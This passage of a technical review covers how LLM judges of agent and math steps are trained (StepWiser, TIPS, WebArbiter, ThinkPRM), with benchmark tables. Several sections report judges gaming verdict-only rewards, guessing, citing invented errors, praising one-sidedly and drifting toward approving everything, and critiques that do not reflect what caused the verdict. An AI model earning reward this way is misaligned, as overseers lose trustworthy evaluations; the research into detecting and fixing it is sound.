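The trained judge's average rating for a run had a correlation of 0.479 with success, higher than its teacher's. For every judge tested, ratings of the last step predicted success much better than ratings of the first. This is unsurprising because most of the evidence is available by the last step, but an agent could benefit most from guidance on early steps.

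SRR-Judge rates each proposed step and rewrites it if the rating is below 4. This raised the success rate of an agent built on QwQ-32B from 5.4% to 9.1% on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, and from 46.0% to 53.3% on Xbench-DeepSearch. These gains depend on the judge's rewrites as well as its ratings, because the agent proposes only one step at a time and the judge supplies the replacement. Some of the benefit may come from DeepSeek-V3.1's skill at searching, passed on through the rewrites. Consistent with this, the gains shrank to about 2 points on each test once the agent had trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's runs.

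When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the agent, SRR-Judge lowered success from 20.7% to 17.0% on BrowseComp and from 67.7% to 62.0% on Xbench-DeepSearch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge can't yet supervise an agent much stronger than itself.

### Scores, chain reactions and cost

As with prompted judges, a long analysis tends to push scores toward 0 or 1, and Khalifa and colleagues list this as a limitation. A step that leaves a 35% chance of success might score 0.02, and several candidates might all score 0.99, giving a search little basis for choosing between them. Web-Shepherd's checklist reduces this problem by averaging over several subgoals.

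In ThinkPRM's single chain of thought, one wrong rejection also makes later ones more likely. R-PRM starts a new analysis for each step, which should limit this effect, although each analysis still begins by reviewing the earlier steps. Analyzing steps separately takes a lot of compute. At ten analyses per step, a nine-step solution needs 90, while ThinkPRM can cover it in one critique.

Even that one critique usually takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, whereas a classifier PRM writes none. But an agent or solver can also read the critique and try again. When Zhao and colleagues gave GenPRM's critiques to two solvers, the solvers' average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.5% over three rounds of revision. Critiques from a similar-sized reasoning model without this training raised it only to 47.2%. Feedback from the larger Web-Shepherd model raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on web tasks from 23.6%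 to 27.9%.

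## Training a judge by rewarding correct verdicts

A judge that learns only by imitation gets no feedback on the critiques it writes itself. Reinforcement learning provides this feedback and needs no example critiques. The judge writes several critiques of the same step, a program compares each verdict with the step's label, and training makes the critiques with correct verdicts more likely.

### One update with four critiques

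The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each critique with the others written for the same step:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is 1 if critique i reaches the right verdict and 0 if it doesn't, G is the number of critiques in the group, and Aᵢ is the advantage of critique i, not of the agent's step. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

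Suppose the refund agent misreads the delivery date, the label for this step is "bad", and the judge writes four critiques:

| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers from "28/04" that the day comes first, so the kettle arrived on May 4 | Bad | 1 | +0.5 |
| Claims that the shop gives refunds for only 14 days and the agent should have said so | Bad | 1 | +0.5 |
| Counts 45 days from April 5 to May 20 and stops there | Good | 0 | −0.5 |
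| Praises the agent's polite tone | Good | 0 | −0.5 |

The update makes every token of the top two critiques more likely and every token of the bottom two less likely. This is crude because the correct subtraction in the third row also becomes less likely. But over many thousands of steps, checking dates should earn more reward than praising the agent's tone.

If all four critiques had given the verdict "bad", each would have received a reward of 1, the average would have been 1, and every advantage would have been 0. The advantages are also 0 when all four verdicts are wrong, so training does not correct a judge that gives the same wrong verdict every time. A judge that is right 90% of the time on a given step produces four matching verdicts in 66% of groups.

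Xiong and colleagues had this problem when training StepWiser. The verdicts of their 7-billion-parameter judge quickly became so uniform that training stalled after about 200 updates. GRPO normally gives no further credit once an update has raised a token's probability by 20%. The team raised this limit to 28% but kept the limit on decreases at 20%, which gives unusual critiques more room to become common. Larger groups also help. With seven critiques per step, the same 90% judge gives the same verdict all seven times in 48% of groups.

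### StepWiser

Xiong and colleagues first taught the solver to write its solutions in longer, self-contained steps called chunks. Splitting a solution at blank lines often separates a phrase such as "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces, and neither part means much alone. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model divide correct solutions into chunks that each served one purpose and ended where the work entered a new phase. They used a program to keep only the divisions that left the original text unchanged, then trained the solver on these. The 7-billion-parameter solver was as accurate on MATH problems after this training as before.

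The chunks mainly helped the judge trained with reinforcement learning. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, they raised its ProcessBench score by 3.7 or 5.2 points, depending on the labeling rule, but changed the scores of classifier PRMs by less than half a point.

StepWiser reads the problem, the solution so far and one new chunk, then writes an analysis that ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It is prompted to check the chunk for explicit errors, but the labels come from rollouts and reflect the solver's chances of success. If the prompt and the label conflict, the judge is rewarded for predicting success rather than for following the prompt.

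| Judge, 7 billion parameters | What it learns from | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier PRM | The same step labels as StepWiser | 39.7 |
| RL-TANGO | Reward for judging the final answer correctly | 43.9 |
| StepWiser | Reward for judging each step correctly | 61.9 |

Most of StepWiser's lead over the classifier comes from finding errors. It located the first error in about 64% of flawed solutions, twice the classifier's share, and accepted slightly more of the error-free ones.

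StepWiser's lead over the classifier shrank from 22 points on ProcessBench to 1.7 points when the judges guided a solver's search. The solver discarded each chunk that the judge rejected and tried again, up to five times. Its average accuracy on two sets of problems was 57.4% without a judge, 61.5% with the classifier and 63.2% with StepWiser. The lead may have shrunk because finding an error helps only if the solver can then write something better.

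### Whether the reward needs step labels

Xiong and colleagues take RL-TANGO's low score as evidence that step labels are a much richer signal than final answers. A newer paper, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, complicates this conclusion. It introduces TIPS, in which the judge writes a critique, labels every step and then predicts whether the whole attempt succeeded. Only this prediction earns a reward. The idea is that a judge that finds the faulty step is more likely to predict the outcome correctly, so the reward also reinforces careful checking.

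Training with TIPS on only 3,200 solutions, each labeled right or wrong as a whole, raised Qwen3-4B's ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 77.7. The thinking version's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Both models started at about the level StepWiser reached after training, so the choice of base model probably explains much of the difference between the methods' scores.

TIPS was less reliable with Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the larger StepWiser judge. The model became better at predicting outcomes, but the accuracy of its step labels peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to detect wrong solutions without locating the errors. A version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 didn't show this decline. Training on step labels may therefore matter most for models that don't already check work step by step.

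TIPS used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems, but this did not make the model a better judge. Its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

For agents, the outcome is weaker evidence about individual steps, and the gains were smaller. TIPS raised the average first-error accuracy of three small models on AgentProcessBench by 2.5 to 5.4 points.

### Learning from its own current mistakes

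Xiong and colleagues also tested an offline version of StepWiser, which imitated a fixed set of critiques with correct verdicts. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 23.1 on ProcessBench, below both a classifier PRM (24.1) and the version trained by reinforcement learning (36.2).

In the offline version, the training loss soon stopped falling. Reinforcement learning samples new critiques at every update and penalizes the wrong ones, so the judge gets feedback on its current mistakes, which a fixed set of correct critiques can't provide. Imitating filtered critiques worked well for ThinkPRM and GenPRM, but they had stronger base models or teachers.

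Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, though. Training the larger StepWiser judge took about five days on eight A100 GPUs, in addition to the two weeks of labeling. The judge generated about 3.3 million critiques over 800 updates, each with 1,024 steps and four critiques per step. TIPS needed only 100 updates, with 32 solutions in each.

### Why judges drift toward approving everything

Rollouts usually label more steps good than bad. In the data from Xiong and colleagues' smaller solver, 56.5% of the labels were good under the ratio rule and 70.2% under the above-zero rule. A judge that approves every step would earn an average reward of 0.57 or 0.70.

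When the judge is unsure, approving therefore earns more reward on average, and each update makes approval slightly more likely. This can reinforce itself, because a judge that approves nearly everything tends to get all four critiques of a bad step wrong. Their advantages are then 0, so they do nothing to correct the judge.

Xiong and colleagues prevent this by discarding good steps until both labels are equally common. The table shows how omitting this balancing affected the 7-billion-parameter judge under the ratio rule. The two accuracies are averages over ProcessBench's four problem sets.

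| Training data | Flawed solutions | Error-free solutions | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 58.9% | 62.8% | 60.5 |
| Unbalanced | 35.8% | 72.8% | 47.9 |

The unbalanced judge accepted more of the error-free solutions but missed far more errors. Its score fell by 12.6 points, and the other two labeling rules produced similar drops.

Another remedy is to change the reward. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trains a judge that marks individual sentences as correct or incorrect. When rewarded only for accurate labels, the judge became worse at spotting incorrect sentences as training went on. It improved steadily only with an extra reward for catching them and an extra penalty for missing them.

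After balanced training, a judge's rejections can be mostly wrong if most of the agent's steps are good. Suppose 90 of 100 steps are good, and the judge rejects 60% of the bad steps and 20% of the good ones. It then rejects 6 bad steps and 18 good ones. A developer may need to require stronger evidence for a rejection than the judge did in training.

### WebArbiter: imitation first, then rewards

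In WebArbiter, Zhang and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning to train judges of web actions. They used Web-Shepherd's roughly 30,000 action pairs, all from tasks in the Mind2Web collection. Training had two stages:

1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote critiques for 10,000 pairs, each stating its criteria before comparing the actions. The judge learned to reproduce these critiques.
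2. The judge wrote its own critiques for the remaining pairs, seven per pair, and earned +1 for choosing the preferred action and −1 for choosing the other.

The second stage maximizes

E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π is the judge in training and π₀ is the judge at the end of the first stage. The KL term measures how far the two have diverged, and β, set to 0.001, determines how much this counts against the judge. The penalty discourages the judge from abandoning the style of reasoning it learned from o3.

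The table shows best-of-N accuracy on WebPRMBench. All rows except the last use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% | 42.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 37.9% | 48.3% |
| Imitation only | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| Both (WebArbiter) | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
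| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |

Reinforcement learning alone produced a judge that did very well on Mind2Web, the source of the training pairs, but worse than the untrained model on WebArena and AssistantBench. A correct verdict gets the same reward whether it comes from a sound general criterion or from a habit that happens to work on Mind2Web tasks, and the judge seems to have learned many such habits. Prompting the judge to state its criteria before judging raised its average to 58.8%.

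The content of the imitated critiques also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues removed the explicit criteria from the critiques before applying reinforcement learning, the judge reached 94.3% on Mind2Web, its best result there, but only 41.5% on WebArena.

The extra data in the second stage doesn't explain the judge's gains. After the first stage, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the judge on the full data to output only the preferred answer. It averaged 58.5%, slightly less than imitation alone.

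WebArbiter's nine-point lead over GPT-5 depends heavily on Mind2Web. On the other three sources, WebArbiter averages 69.6% and GPT-5 66.5%, and GPT-5 is ahead on WebArena. Matching a much larger model on unfamiliar websites is still impressive for a 7-billion-parameter judge, although newer prompted models would presumably do better than GPT-5. WebArbiter also benefits from newer base models, reaching 72.6% with Qwen3-4B and 76.7% with Qwen3-8B.

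### WebArbiter in search

Zhang and colleagues also ran their WebArena-Lite search with WebArbiter as the judge. The table adds the results to the earlier ones for no search and for GPT-4o-mini:

| Judge choosing the actions | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| WebArbiter, 7B | 40.5% | 47.0% |

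WebArbiter beat Web-Shepherd by 6.2 points with the weaker agent and 6.4 with the stronger one. The Web-Shepherd figures, like those without search, come from a different setup, which may account for part of these gaps. WebArbiter beat the prompted judge by 14 to 16 points, and this comparison is more reliable because Zhang and colleagues ran both judges themselves.

The benefit varied by site. With GPT-4o as the agent, WebArbiter raised success on shopping tasks from 23.9% to 44.4%, but on GitLab tasks only from 56.3% to 56.7%.

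### What a verdict-only reward leaves unchecked

Like ThinkPRM's filter, a verdict-only reward ignores the reasoning, so the critique that invented a 14-day refund limit received the same reward as the one that read the date correctly. With two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time on balanced data. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains judges of generated images, warns that judges can easily exploit such a reward by guessing or relying on superficial patterns.

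Trained judges sometimes give correct verdicts with faulty critiques. Two annotators checked TIPS on 60 solutions from ProcessBench. The judge correctly located the first error in 47 of them, but its explanation was wrong in 9 of those 47. On a problem about placing four distinct balls in three identical boxes, StepWiser rightly rejected a chunk that miscounted two of the cases, but it identified only one of the miscounts in its critique and endorsed the other.

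Reinforcement learning can also make critiques worse while verdicts stay accurate. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to list their reasons and then choose the better of two answers. They measured the share of human experts' reasons that also appeared in the judge's list. With a verdict-only reward, this share fell from 25% to 21%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. The judge could apparently earn the same reward without checking evidence.

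Wang and colleagues then multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so that a critique had to get both right. The share of matching reasons rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also improved, with an average accuracy of 84.6% on two tests of whole answers, compared with 80.3% for the same model with a verdict-only reward. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

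Another way to check critiques is to train a second judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade but citing errors that didn't exist. They therefore had experts grade a sample of critiques and used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the cited errors are real and justify the grade. Multiplying the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of the grades. Because the same meta-verifier was used for training and evaluation, part of this gain may come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

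Both methods need expert judgments of reasons or critiques, which cost more than verdict labels. *EnGRICH* (2026) tries to get more use out of these judgments by extracting reusable criteria from human critiques and applying those criteria to data that has only verdict labels. For agents, a program could do some of the checking cheaply. For instance, it could require the judge to quote the shop rule it relies on and give no reward if the quote isn't in the refund policy, as would happen with the critique that invented a 14-day limit.

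## Whether written critiques make judgments more accurate

Writing a critique may make a judge more accurate, because the judge can use what it has written when it reaches a verdict. For example, a judge checking whether a kettle still qualifies for a refund might first write "28/04, so the day comes first" and then use that reading of the date to decide. But the model may also favor a verdict before it writes anything, in which case the critique only justifies a verdict it would have given anyway.

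A developer can separate these hypotheses by training two judges from the same base model, with the same labels and algorithm, and letting only one write a critique before its verdict. If writing the critique improves accuracy, the other judge should be less accurate. Most comparisons between critique-writing judges and classifier PRMs don't isolate the effect of writing because the training differs too. An easier test is to have the judge give its verdict before its critique, so that the critique can't influence the verdict.

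### StepWiser without its critiques

Xiong and colleagues ran the closest match to the first experiment. They trained a version of StepWiser by the same reinforcement learning, on the same rollout labels, but had it output only a verdict. These are the ProcessBench scores with the ratio rule:

| Training | Writes a critique | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier PRM | No | 24.1 | 35.7 |
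| Imitation of filtered critiques | Yes | 23.1 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (StepWiser) | Yes | 36.2 | 60.5 |

The larger StepWiser judge beats the classifier by 24.8 points. Reinforcement learning without written critiques accounts for 12.2 of these points, and adding the critiques accounts for the other 12.6. The smaller judge beats the classifier by 12.1 points, but critiques account for only 1.9 of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reinforcement learning accounts for the other 10.2.

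The split between imitating critiques and reinforcement learning depends on which comes first. If the smaller judge starts by imitating critiques, it loses 1.0 point, and reinforcement learning then adds 13.1. Writing critiques therefore didn't help this judge until training rewarded the verdicts its own critiques led to. The table has no matching figure for the larger judge, so its 12.6 points may also depend on combining the two.

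Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sizes to the base model's reasoning ability, which a judge can use only if it writes a critique. The scores on individual problem sets mostly fit this explanation. Writing critiques added 13.9 points on grade-school problems and 17.8 on MATH for the larger judge, but only 7.1 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The smaller judge gained 4.9 points on grade-school problems and almost nothing on MATH. The larger model solves about 73% of MATH problems and the smaller about 45%, so writing seems to help most where the judge could solve much of the problem itself.

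### Web judges trained on critiques or answers

For WebArbiter, Zhang and colleagues compared training on critiques with training on the preferred answer alone. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on WebPRMBench:

| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, 10,000 pairs | 60.8% | 58.7% | 56.7% | 39.6% | 54.0% |
| Critiques, 10,000 pairs | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 55.6% | 60.3% |
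| Answers only, all pairs | 60.9% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Critiques first, then answers only | 61.2% | 52.7% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Free-form critiques, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 44.6% | 55.2% |
| Critiques with explicit criteria, then reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

With 10,000 pairs, the judge with written critiques scores 6.3 points higher on average than the answer-only judge. Nearly two-thirds of this lead comes from WorkArena, where the answer-only judge did unusually badly. On the other three sources, the lead is about 3 points.

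The critiques came from o3, a much stronger model, so they carried more information than the answers did. Some of the lead could come from o3's knowledge of websites rather than from writing critiques. GenPRM's 15-point lead over a judge trained without critiques has the same problem, because a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote the critiques for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

The fourth row roughly shows how much a judge still benefits from critiques after it stops writing them. This judge scored 2.7 points higher than one trained only on answers, but two of AssistantBench's 30 cases account for more than half of the difference.

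Writing critiques wasn't enough on its own to make judgments more accurate. The judge trained on free-form critiques and then by reinforcement learning averaged 55.2%, slightly below the answer-only judge trained on all the pairs. When the judge stated explicit criteria first, the average rose to 74.6%. However, the free-form judge did best on Mind2Web, which supplies most of the cases, so the gap between free-form and criteria-first critiques shrinks from 19 points to about 7 if every case counts equally. Zhang and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes nothing, so their results don't show how much of WebArbiter's final accuracy depends on writing.

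### Giving the verdict before the critique

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested prompted judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against written criteria, one criterion at a time. Their verdicts then served as rewards for training two small models, and a stronger model graded the trained models on four tests. Two judges, two trained models and four tests gave 16 comparisons.

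Giving the verdict first and the critique afterwards produced the best or joint best result in 12 of the 16 cases. Writing the critique first did so in three, and giving only a verdict also did so in three. Compared directly with the critique-first format, the verdict alone did better in eight cases, worse in seven and the same in one. Writing the critique before the verdict, as is usually advised, therefore gave no overall benefit here.

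The critique's position mattered most for the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, where the verdict-first format was best or tied in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write something false and then base its verdict on it, which may explain why writing the critique first did worse. Adding a critique after the verdict also did better than leaving it out. The later text can't affect the verdict, so this difference has to come from the prompt's wording or from chance. The other judge, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model and can deliberate before answering in any of the three formats, which may be why the order mattered less.

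The verdict-first format was also the most accurate in five of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Judges accepted more of the answers that met a criterion when they gave the verdict first than when they wrote the critique first, but they caught fewer of the answers that didn't. A judge of agent steps that became more lenient in this way would miss more errors.

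These results are compatible with StepWiser's. Qwen2.5-3B had no training in writing critiques that lead to correct verdicts, and before reinforcement learning, the smallest StepWiser judge also gained nothing from critiques. The tasks differ too, since checking whether an answer mentions a side effect requires less reasoning than checking a derivation.

### Accurate verdicts with poor critiques

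Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that judges with similar accuracy can give reasons of very different quality, which suggests that verdicts don't depend closely on the critiques. For example, OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini chose the better of two answers about equally often, but o3-mini's five listed reasons matched those of human experts only about half as well.

One user asked for advertisements for "Tips" of at most 100 characters each. o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred the second answer. The experts faulted the first answer partly for leaving out the name and exceeding the limit, and o3's critique identified both problems. o3-mini's critique praised the second answer for its emoji and for labeling its ads as under 100 characters, a claim the model should have checked. A judge of agent steps could similarly approve a refund because the agent wrote that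 it had verified the date.

A critique with a low match can still be good, because a model can have a sound reason that the experts didn't list. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. But o3-mini's reasons in this example would have supported the second answer even if its ads had been too long.

When Shao and colleagues added their meta-verifier's check for invented errors to the judge's reward, the critiques improved but the grades stayed the same. The grades may never have depended on the invented errors. Alternatively, the judge may have found the real flaw during its chain of thought but described it badly in its final response, which is the part the meta-verifier reads.

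Written reasons and verdicts can also improve together, as they did when Wang and colleagues rewarded both. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a similar connection in judges whose critiques a solver uses to revise its work. They first rewarded these judges only for the solver's success after revision. Depending on the exact reward, the judges became either too cautious, leaving errors in place, or too aggressive, spoiling correct answers. In each case they got better at recognizing either correct or incorrect solutions and worse at recognizing the other.

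Xi and colleagues solved this by rewarding correct verdicts first and then rewarding verdicts and successful revisions together. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter judge and solver on MATH:

| Judge | Accuracy of verdicts | Solver's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 36.9% |
| Imitation of critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| CTRL, rewarded only for successful revision | 69.3% | 46.1% |
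| First stage, rewarded for verdicts | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The first-stage judge was much better than CTRL at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but its critiques did not help the solver any more than CTRL's did. Adding the reward for useful critiques raised verdict accuracy by another 4.1 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, because the second stage doubled the number of updates.

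### Whether critiques help a model revise

A critique could be worth generating even if it doesn't improve the verdict, provided the agent can use it to correct a step. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with JETTS, a benchmark covering mathematics, code and instruction following. A model wrote one answer, a judge rated and critiqued it, and the model could revise up to nine times. The judge then chose the best version.

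Zhou and colleagues compared answers revised after a critique with two alternatives, keeping the first answer and having the judge choose from ten independent answers. They divided the accuracy after revision by the accuracy of the better alternative. For example, if the first answer is right 60% of the time, the answer chosen from ten 64%, and the revised answer 62%, the ratio is 62/64, or about 0.97. The ratio can therefore be below 1 even when critiques improve somewhat on the first answer.

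None of the six judges that could write suitable critiques reached an average ratio of 1; their averages ranged from 0.94 to 0.996. Revision sometimes beat the first answer or choosing from ten answers, but it never clearly beat both on the same dataset. A randomly chosen revision was about as good as the original. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues read, judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticized correct ones for minor style issues, which occasionally led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

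These judges date from 2024, and later results are better. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a single round of feedback improved answers in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The judge had an advantage because it saw the grading criteria before choosing what the model should improve. A second prompt without the criteria then produced the feedback, but the chosen improvements could still carry information about the criteria.

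Shao and colleagues relied heavily on critiques to solve competition problems. Their system started with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. It then repeatedly paired the best proofs with critiques, favoring those that reported errors, and wrote a revision for each pair. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But it also generated a huge number of proofs, so this result doesn't show how much the critiques helped.

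### Steps that only look important

A critique can contribute to an accurate step value only if the judge can work out the step's effect from the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this is possible. They took small Qwen3 models' solutions to mathematics problems and continued each one 50 times from every step. They defined a step's importance as its advantage, but counted a continuation as successful if it reached the same final answer as the original solution, whether or not that answer was correct.

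They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance of that answer by more than 0.1. To reduce noise, they looked for lasting shifts across the whole solution instead of testing each pair of neighboring steps.

A critique could easily praise two similar-looking steps as careful self-checking when only one of them affected the outcome. In one geometry solution, a step suggests that the problem may have been misunderstood and should be checked again. Another suggests that point A may be in the wrong place. The first step had no effect, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

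Du and colleagues prompted four reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate every step from −1 to 1. They also trained classifier PRMs from the same four models. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that labeled every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. They therefore ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured average precision, which is high when the consequential steps are near the top and about 0.02 for a random ranking.

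Because the labels contain noise, even a perfect judge couldn't score 1. Du and colleagues estimated the best achievable score by using half of the continuations to predict labels calculated from the other half. The best prompted judge reached about a ninth of that score on held-out problems and a sixth on problems from a competition that the training data didn't cover.

The classifiers did better than the prompted judges, but mainly on solutions with a wrong final answer. On these, they scored 0.28 to 0.30 on the held-out problems, about half the ceiling. On solutions with a correct answer, they scored 0.07 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64, and larger models were barely better than smaller ones. The classifiers did better even though they wrote nothing and the prompted judges could reason at length, so training on measured effects evidently mattered more here than written reasoning.

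The classifiers may understand less than the better results on wrong solutions suggest, because the consequential step in many of those solutions is the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognize. Both kinds of judge did worse when the target was the chance of a correct answer, which is closer to what agent developers mean by step value.

Some of the difficulty comes from the definition of advantage. If the refund agent always looks up the order first, the lookup has an advantage of zero, even though the refund is impossible without it. A critique that correctly calls the lookup essential to the task therefore overstates its advantage. To estimate the advantage, the judge needs to know what this agent would otherwise have done, and the text of one run may contain little evidence of that.

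### Whether the critique caused the verdict

A critique is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the verdict. A critique can be clear, and even correct, without being faithful.

Du and colleagues ran a test close to this question, because the task was a judgment. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, had to decide whether the writer of a personal anecdote was in the wrong. They chose 100 anecdotes where most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, then added a cue to the prompt suggesting the writer was not. The model judged the writer not in the wrong 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it.

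They then continued the reasoning many times from each step, as before. Without the cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final verdict. With the cue, only 15% did. In the rest, the model kept reasoning although the verdict was already predictable.

The reasoning may still have been useful. A judge that reliably subtracts two dates will also reach the same verdict from every point in its calculation, but it may need to write the calculation down. Rerunning the judge from each step shows when its verdict becomes predictable, and removing the written reasoning, as in StepWiser, shows whether the judge needs it. A developer would have to run both tests to learn what a critique does. They could also change one fact in the critique, such as the delivery date, and let the judge finish to see whether the verdict depends on that fact.

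More capable models may be able to work out more of a judgment without visible reasoning, so they may need to write less. If so, critiques will add less accuracy as models improve, and their text will be weaker evidence of how a judge reached its verdict. In StepWiser, the gain from writing was greater for the larger of the two models, but both were small, so the trend may not continue.

### What critiques are good for when accuracy doesn't rise

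A critique can justify a verdict without having caused it. If a judge rejects a refund decision and writes that the kettle arrived on May 4, a reviewer can check the date in the order record, something a score of 0.2 alone wouldn't allow. A correct date supports the verdict whether the judge relied on it or added it later. If the date is wrong, the reviewer has a reason to judge the step again.

Checking a reported error is also easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues used this to automate the labeling of new proofs:

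1. The judge writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports errors, the meta-verifier checks several times whether they are real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough critiques with the lowest grade pass this check, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no critique reports a confirmed error, the proof gets full marks.
5. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

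This process replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with the experts' in spot checks. A similar process could settle disputes about an agent's steps. If the shop's staff object to a low score, a reviewer can check the rule or date that the judge cited instead of rereading the whole run. Approvals are harder to audit because they often cite no specific error or fact, so Shao and colleagues gave full marks only after repeated attempts to find an error had failed.

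Critiques also help with debugging. If many of them mention a 14-day refund limit that the shop doesn't have, the developer can correct the prompt or the training data. They are much less useful for finding a bias that doesn't appear in them. A judge that gives longer explanations higher scores may produce critiques that justify every score by the refund policy. To find this bias, the developer has to lengthen an explanation without changing the action and check whether the score changes.

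When critiques are needed only for audits and disputes, the judge can write them after the verdict, and only for the steps someone wants to examine. The rest of the run then takes little more compute than it would with a judge that gives only verdicts.

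## How much accuracy extra computation on judging buys

A judge that writes critiques can usually spend more computation on the same step, whereas a classifier PRM returns the same score however often it runs. A developer can spend the extra computation in several ways:

- **A longer critique:** the judge deliberates for 5,000 tokens instead of 500 about whether the refund agent misread the delivery date.
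- **A forced second look:** when the judge finishes, a program adds a phrase such as "Let's verify again", and the judge continues.
- **Several critiques:** the judge assesses the step five times from scratch, and a program takes the majority verdict or the average score.
- **Separate checks:** the judge writes one critique for each step of the run instead of covering all of them in a single critique.

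A judge can use extra computation to write a longer critique or take a second look, which is called sequential scaling because later text can build on earlier text. It can also sample several critiques independently, which is called parallel scaling.

### Longer critiques

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how longer critiques affect judging accuracy on very hard mathematics. The benchmark contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to problems from recent competitions. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a judge usually can't compare the final answer with one it remembers. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, depends on an earlier mistake or relies on a result that the solver hasn't justified.

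The step-level score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on correct steps and one on wrong steps. Three of the judges have adjustable reasoning effort:

| Judge | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | about 76 | 85.8 |

The low-effort figure for GPT-5 is calculated from the 12.3% relative gain that Pandit and colleagues report. The 20-billion-parameter model at high effort beat the 120-billion-parameter model at low effort by more than 9 points, so a developer may gain more by raising a small judge's effort than by switching to a larger judge.

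High effort doesn't make every judge reliable. Weak judges approved almost every step, and a classifier PRM that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored only 37.3 at finding the first error here. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a reasoning model, approved a step at its highest setting in which the solver claimed two polynomials were equal after checking only one point.

When Pandit and colleagues asked judges to label every step instead of giving only the position of the first error, GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. But 11 of the 23 judges did worse, including Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling every step forces closer inspection, which helps only judges that can inspect steps well.

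### A forced second look

Khalifa and colleagues had judges recheck their judgments on 200 Omni-MATH problems from ProcessBench. Their trained judge, ThinkPRM, made better use of the extra tokens than the same base model without that training, which got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM also beat a classifier PRM built on the same base model by 15 F1 points.

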